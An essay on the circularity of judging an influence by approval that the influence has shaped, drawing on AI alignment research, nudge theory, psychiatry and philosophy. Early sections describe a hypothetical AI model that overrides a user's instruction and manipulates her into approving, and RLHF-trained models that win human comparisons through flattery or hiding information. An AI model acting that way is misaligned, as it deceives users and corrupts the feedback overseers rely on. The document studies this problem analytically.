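# Circularity in endorsement tests: judging influence by an approval that the influence has shaped

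## How a test of approval becomes circular

An endorsement test counts an influence on a person as acceptable if a specified judge, usually that person, approves of it. People apply such tests, usually without calling them that, to upbringing, schooling, advertising, nudges and medical treatment. For example, when a patient who resisted a treatment is glad of it afterwards, her relatives take this as a sign that the doctors did right. The test becomes circular when the influence has also shaped the approval. The patient may be glad because the treatment helped her, or because one of its effects was to make her glad, and her gladness alone does not show which. Researchers in artificial intelligence have met the same problem, because a system that learns to please people can succeed by changing what pleases them.

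Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this circularity with an invented case. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than steadily encouraging her to eat well. So it drops her original instruction and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up content and sincerely endorses what the assistant did, though the outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

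Whether the assistant passes depends on the judge, meaning the person, or the state of a person, whose approval the test counts. If the judge is the later Alice, the assistant passes because of what it did to her. This is self-validating influence, which is influence that causes the approval used to judge it acceptable. The term is neutral, and also covers a teacher who gives a child a taste for reading that the child is grateful for as an adult. But the approval no longer works as a check, because an Alice whose worries the assistant has soothed will probably approve whether or not the food is harming her.

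Endorsement tests remain appealing despite this weakness because the alternatives also have drawbacks. An evaluator who overrules Alice replaces her opinion of how she should live with someone else's. Asking Alice also means the evaluator doesn't have to decide what is good for her, a decision that a company with millions of users could hardly make well for each of them. Forbidding all influence would go too far because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the person may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes a similar argument about recommender systems, the software that picks a user's next video or article. Users often consent to having their tastes changed, so a ban would go against their wishes. A system that learned their meta-preferences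 (preferences about which preferences to have) could serve them better and still respect their autonomy.

### How influence reaches the verdict

An influence can change the values a person uses to judge it. When a convert to a cause assesses the campaign that recruited him, he uses standards he took from it. He may know every fact about how the campaign worked and still approve of it.

Influence can also leave a person's values alone and change the information they work on. An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to tamper with people's beliefs, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a very small example in which an agent opens or closes a door. This changes what a person believes about the next room, and therefore what the person wants the agent to do. Similarly, a homeowner who wants a dry house may approve of the builder who plastered over the damp. Her values haven't changed,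 and she would stop approving if someone showed her the damp, whereas the convert might still approve after learning all the facts.

Finally, an influence can go straight for the expression of approval. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare finished answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Without special measures, Carroll and colleagues warn, such training may lead a model to win the comparison by any available means, among them flattery and an air of authority. A flattered annotator can go home with the same values and the same beliefs about the subject, having picked the worse answer. (They also list hiding information, which is the builder's method.)

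The three mix in practice. Soothing Alice may have made her care less about her health, lowered her estimate of the danger, or both, and the story does not include enough detail to tell which.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers often infer approval from behaviour, such as what a user clicks on or comes back to. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how this can create a loop: people choose content partly by their existing interests, the content changes those interests, and the changed interests guide the next choice. A repeated choice may therefore reflect an older preference, earlier exposure, or both. A user's next prompt to an AI assistant may also partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. Other experiences can weaken the loop, so it does not always escalate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also allows that optimization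 can change preferences as a by-product, as when a recommender that aims at immediate enjoyment serves more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content.

This is a problem for anyone who wants AI to give people what they prefer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that trying to do so is futile unless we acknowledge that AI can change human preferences.

### A model in which the judge can change

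Carroll and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually describes a decision problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A system takes an action, the world moves to the next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and a reward function gives the step a number. The developers look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. When the reward function stands for what a person wants, this set-up assumes that the person's wants do not change.

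Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) drops the assumption. It gives the person a cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how they would score a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's cognitive state just as they can change the world. The same event can therefore receive different scores, depending on which cognitive state's reward function is used.

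In symbols, a DR-MDP is a tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states of the world, $\Theta$ the set of cognitive states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state of the world together with the next state of the person. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to the step. An ordinary MDP is the case in which $\Theta$ has one member. Over $H$ steps the total is

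$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and the model leaves open which $\theta$ belongs in the subscript. Writing $\theta_0$ makes the judge the person at the start, $\theta_t$ the person at each moment, and $\theta_H$ the person at the end. To adopt an endorsement test, in this notation, is to fill in the subscript. If some policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, it is the natural one to choose, although adding up the scores of the person at each moment can even then favour a different policy. Where no policy is best by all of those reward functions, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

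The symbol $\theta$ covers both values and beliefs, so the model does not distinguish the convert from the homeowner with the damp wall. Carroll and colleagues combine the two deliberately, because existing techniques for learning what people want pick up beliefs, moods and biases along with preferences, and they doubt that anyone can fully separate them. They grant that it seems strange to call a mere change of belief a change of reward. A designer could score every step as the person would score it with correct beliefs, but the designer would still be choosing which version of the person should judge.

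### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has two cognitive states and two actions. At each step, an AI system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. With his original values, Bob scores every exposure at −100, including any that would happen after he had become a conspiracy theorist. Once converted, he scores every exposure at +100, including any that would happen after he had returned to his original state. For simplicity, doing nothing scores 0 under both sets of values.

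Now suppose the system exposes Bob at every one of $H$ steps. Original Bob scores the whole course at −100$H$. If Bob instead judges each exposure by the values he has at the time, he scores the first at −100 and, as a convert, the other $H$ − 1 at 100 each, for a total of 100($H$ − 2). If he judges them all by the values he has at the end, he scores every exposure at 100, including the first, for a total of 100$H$.

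| Judge | Total for constant exposure | 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob before the first exposure | −100$H$ | −100 | −200 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100($H$ − 2) | −100 | 0 | 800 |
| Bob after the last exposure | 100$H$ | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

If Bob's approval is scored at each moment, exposure beats inaction over three or more steps, because the convert's approval outweighs the one bad score at the start. If Bob judges only from the end, a single step is enough. This second case shows the circularity clearly, because the action being judged also determines who judges it. If the system does nothing, the original Bob looks back at the end, whereas if it exposes him, the convert does, and each approves of the course of action that produced him.

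Scoring inaction at zero is a simplification. In a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's, the original judge gives inaction 10 per step and the changed judge gives it −100. With those figures, original Bob scores $H$ steps of inaction at 10$H$ and converted Bob scores them at −100$H$, so the two disagree even more sharply. The moment-by-moment judge still prefers exposure when there are three or more steps (100 against 30 at three steps).

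Someone could object that the example is rigged, since if Bob really dreads conversion, he ought to score the first exposure far below −100, and lower still the longer the process will run. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could keep escalating forever. Adding their scores makes sense only if a point from one Bob is worth a point from the other, which is a contested assumption. The objection does weaken the moment-by-moment total, which combines both Bobs' scores, but not the other two totals, which each use the scores of only one Bob. The figures are invented, and the example shows only that a rule that looks reasonable can favour converting someone against his wishes. How often real systems do so is an empirical question.

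Developers choose which point in time the user's preferences are taken from, whether or not they think about it. A recommender that learns from clicks uses the preferences users have at each moment. RLHF resembles using the preferences people have at the end, because annotators judge a finished answer. Carroll and colleagues caution that both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

### The same numbers in a different story

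Most readers will side with original Bob, but a mathematically identical example makes it hard to turn that reaction into a rule such as "never count the approval of the person the influence produced". Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. A nudge leaves her energized, and she then scores nudges at +100, even for hypothetical occasions on which she would be tired and would not want them.

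Diana's problem is Bob's with "nudge" in place of "exposure" and "tired" in place of "original". The transitions and scores are the same. Yet many people would say that energized Diana is a better judge than tired Diana. A rule that uses only states, actions, transitions and scores must treat the two cases alike, so if original Bob and energized Diana are the right judges, the rule will be wrong about one of them. The same numbers could also describe a pupil who comes to love mathematics or a recruit who comes to love a sect, and nothing in them would distinguish education from indoctrination.

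The argument requires only two cases that share a structure but have different right answers, so the intuition about Diana can be uncertain. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that she rightly does not want to be bothered, in which case the nudge is paternalistic.

A more serious reply is that the model omits relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly good for people; Diana may have hired the trainer; someone may have kept Bob away from other sources. With these facts in the description, the two cases no longer match. Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but answer that in practice it will be very hard to elicit everything relevant from people and write it into their reward functions. It seems right that a richer description could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. But someone still has to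 decide that truth, consent, or access to other sources makes the difference, and that decision does not follow from anyone's scores.

Changing the notation does not help either. A designer could treat the person's cognitive state as one more feature of the world and write a single reward function over the enlarged state. On the most straightforward reading, this makes the person at each moment the judge of that moment; any other reading leaves the choice of judge open. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, once a designer has decided how to score whole histories, an ordinary MDP can always reproduce that choice, if necessary by storing the full history in the state. The standard formalism can therefore implement any choice of judge, but it gives no reason for choosing one. They compare eight objectives built on their model and find that each either permits influence that seems undesirable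 or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only policy left.

A defender of endorsement tests therefore has to justify the choice of judge on other grounds. The judge could be the person after the influence, who at least knows what the change is like, or the person before it, whom the influence had not yet affected. It could also be the person as they would be with full information and time to reflect, other people who never underwent the influence, or some combination of these. Which of these, if any, avoids the circularity?

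## Trusting the approval people give after they have changed

The post-influence standard judges an influence by the values a person holds after it. It gave a bad result for Bob, whose converted self strongly approved of his own conversion, but it has much in its favor. The later person has lived with the outcome, which the earlier person could only imagine. She usually knows more, because she remembers what she used to want and has found out what she got, and she bears the consequences.

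Education is the best example of why approval given after a change can be trusted. A child who resists learning to read cannot yet appreciate books, partly because he lacks the skill to read them. If only his earlier approval counted, a teacher could hardly ever justify teaching him to value something new. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) describes a similar process in adults learning what suits them. Someone who dreams of being an astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. She keeps skipping the gym, finds that she doesn't mind, and loves the course, so perhaps a research job on the ground would suit her better. Her later preference draws on experience she lacked when she started.

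### Nudges and the person's own judgment

In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, as a reminder or a default setting does. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that the goal is welfare, and that people's judgments are a good though imperfect test of it. He accepts a mild form of paternalism, and offers the criterion as a limit on what paternalists may do rather than as a defence against the charge of paternalism. A nudge that meets the criterion is like a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but to a destination the driver has picked.

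The phrase "as judged by themselves" does not specify whether people judge before the nudge or after it. Sunstein sorts nudges into three categories, and in two of them the timing makes no difference. One covers people who already have a clear preference that the nudge helps them satisfy. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, and his doctor's text messages remind him. The other covers people who recognize that they have a self-control problem. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and he quits after his government puts graphic images on cigarette packets. Both men would approve of the nudge beforehand and do approve of it afterwards.

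Sunstein thinks such cases are common. He asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent agreed that they did. (His question began by telling them that many people believe they have one, which may have raised the figure.)

The remaining category is the difficult one, because the nudge itself produces the preference. Mary is automatically enrolled in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less, and she prefers it. If her default had been the expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred Gold. Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead.

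Sunstein concedes that whichever way someone nudges Mary and Thomas, they will agree that they are better off, so the criterion gives no unique answer. To choose between the two worlds, he thinks we would have to look into people's welfare directly, or perhaps find out what informed people typically select when they have to make an active choice. He maintains that the criterion still rules out some nudges. If an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria and Gretchen starts eating them but dislikes them, the nudge fails the test. But he admits that this may be little comfort when a nudge has altered someone's preferences, and he recalls the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother. The criterion catches influences that leave people unhappy with the result, so it is weakest against anyone who is good at making people happy with whatever they get.

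The economist Robert Sugden, whose criticism Sunstein was answering, had argued that the criterion works for self-control problems but that these are rare. In other cases, he thought, it depends on "latent preferences", meaning what a person would choose, free of error, however the options were presented. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins 2018) reproduces part of Sugden's reply to Sunstein, which challenges the assumption that Thomas has a settled view once the doctor has nudged him. If, shortly before surgery, Thomas looks at a medical website that emphasizes the risks, he may wish he had refused. His judgment about what makes him better off changes with the context, so it cannot determine the context in which he should choose. Sugden concludes that the criterion does need latent preferences, and he doubts that people have them. He therefore rejects the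 claim in Sunstein's 2017 article that it is often reasonable to credit people with prior preferences that ignorance or bias keeps them from satisfying.

Each seems right about some cases. Luke would still want to take his medicine whatever website he read, while Thomas might change his mind about the operation by the end of the afternoon. Sugden's objection has less force when the influence is slow and lasting. Someone changed by years of schooling does not change back after reading a web page, but her judgment is stable partly because of that schooling.

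Fabian and Dold worry instead that relying on approval after the fact would license manipulation. Two researchers had suggested that cafeterias use smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that leads people to take too much food, and had argued that customers were no less satisfied. But the size of a plate also tells people how much it is normal to eat. The small plates may have added social pressure where there was no bias to correct, and customers could be satisfied in either case. Fabian and Dold point out that nobody had established what the customers wanted beforehand.

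### When every convert approves

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Having a child and going to war are common examples. Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014) uses a fanciful one. You have one chance to become a vampire, a modern one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, but also become an undead monster. You ask your friends and relatives for advice and discover that they have all already converted, and they tell you it is the best thing ever.

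If people who have become vampires all recommend it, their advice should probably persuade you less than if they all recommended a restaurant, because becoming vampires changed the standards they judge by. New Statesman's *Thought experiment 4* (2024) points out that things that might make you miserable as a vampire, such as the diet of blood, don't trouble those who have become one. The vampires may be honest, and right that they are happy. Asking more of them would not help much, because the same change shaped every answer. It would be more useful to ask people who turned down the offer how they feel about it, and they may well be content too.

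Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the criterion is indeterminate for experiences like this, since people might be happy with their choice either way. They think that a direct comparison of welfare may settle the matter, despite serious questions about whether the goods of such different lives are comparable at all. Sunstein's remedy for Mary is thus harder to apply here. An adviser can compare two health plans by price and cover, but there may be no common scale for a human life and a vampire's. (Cases of this kind led the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to propose an alternative test that draws on a person's values at different times.)

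According to the New Statesman, another philosopher, Farbod Akhlaghi, holds that people should exercise some control over any decision that may transform them. On that view, someone who tricked you into becoming a vampire would have wronged you even if you were always delighted to be one.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often rely on their future approval when they decide what to do. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning seems good, but it is clearly bad when the gladness would be unreasonable, as with a drug that made her choose terribly and feel happy about it, or when misleading evidence would cause the gladness. Harman sets those cases aside and asks whether the reasoning is sound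 when the later gladness is reasonable and well informed.

Harman's main counterexample is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking about conceiving a child. If she does, she will love the child and be glad that he exists, but she should still wait. In a second example, parents can choose whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose deafness has helped form his character. They will love him as he is and be glad of their choice. Harman believes that they should still choose the implant. Many advocates for deaf people disagree, but the teenager's case is enough to support her point.

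The reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know or evaluate the facts. This is close to the case for the later self at the start of this section. Its appeal comes from a similar principle about belief, that it makes sense to treat your future self as an expert if she will be at least as well informed as you are. Harman says that this may work for beliefs because they aim at the truth, and the truth about a given question stays the same.

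Preferences are different because what it is reasonable to prefer can change even if nobody learns anything. The young mother may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. She can still reasonably prefer that she had her child, because she loves him. Before she conceived, there was no child to love, so she did not have that reason. The inference therefore fails at the step from "this preference will be reasonable then" to "this preference is reasonable now".

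If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that as well, so by the same reasoning she should both conceive now and not conceive now. Harman agrees that this contradiction shows something has gone wrong, but thinks it does not identify the error. It could just as easily suggest that both choices are fine, whereas Harman thinks that conceiving at fourteen is a mistake however glad the girl will be. Comparing how glad she would be in each case does not help either. A mother of four who is barely making ends meet would be more intensely glad of a fifth child than of having stopped at four, though she knows that a fifth would leave the whole family worse off.

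Harman also considers the diagnosis that the reasoning is circular, because nobody can justify an action by a fact that depends on their doing it. She doubts that this captures everything wrong with the bad cases. It also seems to rule out the good one, since tomorrow's gladness about the paper depends on working tonight. On her account, that gladness is trustworthy because things will go better if she works, and this fact explains both why she will be glad and why she should work. Her gladness therefore indicates that working is the right choice but doesn't make it right.

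Gladness from other sources is a poor guide. Harman's partial list of these sources includes love for a particular person and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Her example of joining the Army Reserves is closest to the influences discussed here. Training would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and would also make her value those traits, which she does not value now. She concludes that her predicted gladness is not a good reason to enlist, though there may be other reasons.

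On Harman's account, an evaluator needs to find out why Alice, the woman whose assistant soothed her worries about her health, is content. Her approval is evidence in the assistant's favour if she is content because her life has gone better, but not if the soothing would have made her content either way. The evaluator has to use something other than her approval to learn how her life has gone. Alice may be unable to do this herself. Harman notes that someone who doesn't know what is distorting her gladness may reason perfectly well and still reach a false conclusion.

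A stricter test would also require that the person would have regretted the alternative. Harman considers the principle that someone should act if she would reasonably be glad to have done so and would reasonably regret not having done so. None of her cases refutes it, though she leaves open whether others could. Luke's text messages would probably pass, since without them he would regret the missed doses. Bob's exposure to conspiracy theories would not pass, because if he had never been converted, he would not regret missing it.

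### Treating patients against their will

Psychiatrists sometimes justify involuntary treatment by the approval they expect from the patient later. In 1975, Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, called this idea the "Thank You Theory" of civil commitment, the legal power to confine people for psychiatric care. Peele (1976), in a review of Stone's book *Mental Health and Law*, explains that under this theory commitment is acceptable if the patient, once he is thinking rationally again, would thank the doctors for having confined and treated him despite his objections. Stone's other conditions included a reliable diagnosis, an assurance of effective treatment, and a refusal that the patient was not competent to make. In another review, Robitscher quotes a further test, which is whether a reasonable person with so serious an illness would give up some freedom in that particular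 institution for treatment with known results.

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, checked whether patients do change their minds. They interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them involuntary, within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and about 270 of them again some weeks after discharge (the article gives the interval as four to eight weeks in one place and two to six in another). Of 64 patients who had denied needing hospital, 33 now said that they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 changed their minds in the opposite direction. But some of the 64 had entered voluntarily despite their doubts. Among patients admitted against their will, 61 percent still thought that they had not needed it.

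*Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, by Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, reports a much larger study in eleven European countries. The researchers interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in the first week and later asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, whether it had been right to admit them. If scores above 5 count as approval, 55 percent approved after one month and 63 percent after three. At three months, approval ranged from 46 percent at the Swedish site to 86 percent at the Italian one. A linked study in England followed patients for a year, after which 40 percent of those the researchers could still interview thought their admission was justified.

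| Study | Patients who answered | When | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | 64 who had denied needing hospital | Weeks after discharge | 52% |
| Priebe and colleagues, eleven countries | 1,732 involuntary patients | One month after admission | 55% |
| Priebe and colleagues, eleven countries | 1,497 involuntary patients | Three months after admission | 63% |
| Linked English study | 396 involuntary patients | One year after admission | 40% |

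These percentages do not all measure a change of mind. Gardner and colleagues looked separately at people who had objected, whereas the European and English figures include patients who may have agreed from the start. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, notes that the English researchers did not report how many patients had wanted to be in hospital at intake, though about a quarter of a subsample of 59 had thought it necessary at the time. Many patients also dropped out. The European team interviewed only half of those eligible, and people who resented their treatment may have been less willing to talk.

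Approval was not automatic, then, and gratitude was less common. Gardner and colleagues found that patients' memories of coercion did not soften, and that 20 of the 45 who had felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 13 of the 18 who had not. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognized at discharge that they had needed to be there, but little more than a third were pleased about it. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports that many people with long-standing eating disorders acknowledge that inpatient or involuntary care was necessary but look back on it negatively. A person can accept the result and still object to how others brought it about, so a test of approval has to specify which of the two it concerns.

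It is less clear what the approval proves, because the treatment acted on the mind that gives it. Gardner and colleagues ruled out the possibility that treatment had merely lifted patients' spirits. That should have made patients look back more kindly on everything about their admission, but their ratings of its fairness and of the pressure on them did not improve. The hospital also didn't win over every patient, unlike Bob's conspiracy theories, which win him over every time. But partial approval can still be uninformative. An approval rate of 63 percent might mean that treatment helped 63 percent of patients and they said so, or that a hospital stay wins over 63 percent of patients whether or not it helps them.

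To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare approval with a separate measure of need or benefit, and the comparisons so far conflict. In England, patients who were functioning worse at the outset were more likely to call their admission justified later, as expected if approval reflects need. In the eleven-country study, however, initial symptom severity made no difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors, and Gardner and colleagues found no difference in severity between patients who changed their minds and those who did not. How staff treated patients may also matter. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 57.7 percent of European patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6 percent of the rest.

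Stone would presumably reply that the illness had distorted the patient's refusal, so the doctors were repairing her judgment when they changed it. That is a good reason to trust her later verdict, provided there is evidence of her recovery other than the verdict itself. In practice, recovery and approval are easily confused. Clinicians speak of "insight", which includes a patient's recognition that she is ill, and in the South African study patients with good insight were more often pleased about their admission. Priebe and colleagues suggest that a lack of insight may explain why patients with schizophrenia took a more negative view. They may be right, but a hospital could give the same explanation for objections from patients it should never have admitted. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that some objectors may have been right and that the researchers had no way of checking. Patients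 who thought their admission was wrong told Katsakou and her colleagues that less coercive help could have dealt with their problems, which is not an irrational view.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, argues that later approval does not cancel a patient's refusal, but that if enough patients come to approve, doctors may have been right not to give such refusals too much weight. Even this modest conclusion assumes that patients judge better after treatment than before it. A doctor who could show, with evidence other than her approval, that a patient now reasons more clearly than she did on admission would have grounds for trusting her view of the treatment, whether she approves of it or says he should have let her go home.

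## Adaptive preferences and the history of an approval

Evaluators often lack separate evidence that an influence has helped someone, but they can still ask how the person came to approve of it. Suppose one patient came to approve of her treatment after weeks of thinking it over, and another did so because the staff on her ward gave privileges to grateful patients. Both may describe their treatment in the same words, but most people would trust only the first patient's approval. Several philosophers hold that an approval counts only if the person formed it in the right way. An endorsement test could then accept later approval only when it has a good history, provided that someone can say which histories are good and find out how the person formed the approval.

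### The fox and the grapes

In a fable by Aesop, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, which is a preference formed in response to limited options, often by ceasing to want what is out of reach. He was arguing against the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects never to have them, so his preferences are a poor justification for leaving him without any. The exclusion is therefore a self-validating influence, although nobody set out to change the fox's mind.

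The preface to a later edition of the book also points out that if people's wants adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so a rule requiring a government to satisfy wants gives it no guidance. Sunstein's criterion had the same problem in Mary's case, because she would have been happy with whichever health plan was her default.

Fitting one's wants to the world is sometimes sensible, and Stoics and Buddhists recommend it. Elster calls doing this deliberately "character planning". A runner with a ruined knee might decide to take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Another runner with the same injury might find, a few months later, that running had always bored him. Both end up content without running, but only the first chose to change. The second man's preference changed "behind his back", as Elster puts it. Elster also noticed that character planners tend to raise their opinion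 of what they can have, while people who adapt unconsciously tend to lower their opinion of what they can't, often by more than they need to.

It is difficult to say exactly what separates the two. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, finds three different answers in Elster's book and rejects them all. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but deliberate planning has causes too. He calls it unconscious, but hardly anyone consciously cultivates a desire for dinner or sleep, and those desires are not suspect. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas meta-preferences shape planned ones. Against this, Colburn uses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband hates washing the dishes and wishes that she didn't. If that wish eventually removes her dislike, a meta-preference has done the shaping,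 but her upbringing may have produced the meta-preference in the same way as the fox's situation produced his. (Adding further levels of approval only moves the problem up.)

Elster, who had no positive definition of an autonomous desire, treated autonomy as whatever is left after removing the desires that a faulty process has shaped. Colburn objects that this is circular, because explaining why those processes are faulty requires knowing what autonomy is.

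### What widows and widowers reported in Bengal

The best-known evidence that hardship can change how people assess themselves comes from a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted it the year after the Bengal famine, and the economist Amartya Sen later drew attention to the answers of widows and widowers.

| How they described their health | Widowers | Widows |
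|---|---|---|
| "Ill" or "indifferent" | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| "Indifferent" only | 45.6% | 0% |

Widows were among the most deprived people in rural India, and Sen did not believe they were so much healthier than the men. He thought they had learned to expect little and did not see their condition as something to complain about.

Subtracting the lower row from the upper one shows that 2.9 percent of widowers and 2.5 percent of widows called themselves ill. These shares are almost equal, so nearly the whole gap is in "indifferent" health. Sen pointed out that there are clearer medical standards for being ill, whereas people who rate their health as indifferent are comparing it with the health they think they should have. If his interpretation is right, hardship affected the widows' answers mainly where they had to supply the standard themselves. That is worrying for endorsement tests, because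 "Are you glad this happened to you?" also requires people to supply their own standard.

The figures do not prove that the widows misjudged their health. Some may have known they were unwell but not wanted to tell an interviewer, in which case their circumstances had changed what they said but not what they thought. The widowers could also have been complaining too much. Deciding who was wrong requires other evidence about the health of both groups.

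Later Indian surveys contain a similar puzzle on a larger scale. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) finds that people in Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Punjab consistently report more illness than the national average, and people in Bihar, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh far less, even though the surveys' definitions of ill health changed over the years. Yet people in Kerala live considerably longer than people in Bihar. Sen's explanation is that people with more schooling and better access to doctors recognize more of their illnesses. Researchers can check these reports against death rates, but no comparable measure exists for whether someone was right to become religious or to give up a career, which is one reason to look at how the approval arose instead.

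### Power that produces its own acceptance

Bernard Williams applied the idea to politics. A state that claims authority over people owes them a justification of its power, but Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, observes that coercive power can drill people into accepting it. He therefore endorses what he calls the critical theory principle, under which someone's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. He considers it an easy case when women or members of a subordinate race accept the reasons others give for their subordination. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes the same worry, that people's willingness to accept a regime may simply be a product of its power.

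If we replace "power" with "influence", the principle disqualifies the approval of converted Bob, and of Alice after her assistant has soothed her. But it seems to disqualify too much. Suppose a state forces children to go to school, and as adults they support compulsory schooling. They have seen how hard life is for people who can't read, and they have studied figures on health and earnings. The state's power produced their support, because without that power many of them could not have read the figures. Taken literally, the principle disqualifies their support too, even though they have good reasons for it that someone who had never been to school could check.

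Williams was aware of this difficulty. He calls the principle sound but says it is hard to decide what counts as having been "produced by" power in the relevant sense. He had discussed the problem at more length in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). There he argues that a belief is not unsound just because someone's power caused it. Pupils usually begin school under some kind of coercion, and a good teacher replaces that with other powers of persuasion. Much successful education, he writes, is "a benign form of seduction". He also rejects an approach associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which asks what people would agree on in a discussion free of improper power. Williams doubts that anyone can specify in advance which kinds of power are improper.

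His own test asks whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He imagines a disadvantaged group whose members think their society is just, then realize they think so only because more powerful people taught them to. The teachers' authority comes from the social system, so it is sound only if the system is just. But the teachers' belief in their own authority can be explained whether or not the system is just. If the group members have no other way to assess what they were taught, they have no reason to go on believing it.

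Mathematics lessons, by contrast, pass the test. No one has an obvious reason to teach false mathematics, and the lessons give pupils some idea of how to check a result without the teacher. The adults who support compulsory schooling also pass, as long as their evidence does not rest on the school's word. They fail if they support it only because they read in a civics textbook that the state knows best. This reading fits Williams's fullest statement, which says that people have no reason to keep a moral belief once they learn that someone else's power is their *sole* reason for holding it and that the belief serves that person's interests.

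This seems the best way to understand the principle, but it makes approval less important. To know whether power is the only thing supporting someone's acceptance, an evaluator has to look at the person's other reasons and decide whether any are good. The evaluator's judgment then depends mostly on those reasons, and the person's acceptance of them adds little.

Williams also recognizes that the test's result depends on where people start. Almost any belief will survive if they judge its history by everything they currently believe, but the test adds nothing distinctive if they take an entirely external point of view. He suggests that they start from their present beliefs and question them in stages, and he notes that in fairly closed societies an outside influence often prompts this questioning. Anyone who wanted a belief to pass would therefore have a good reason to keep outsiders away.

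### Three tests of how a preference arose

John Christman (1991) tried to say more precisely what a good history looks like. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes his account. On that account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

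Christman later changed the question to whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on it critically, under a variety of conditions and in light of how it arose (2009 version, quoted in Quante 2012, *Autonomous by default*). Alienation here means feeling and judging that she could not keep the value as part of an acceptable story of her life. Her reflection must again be free of distortion.

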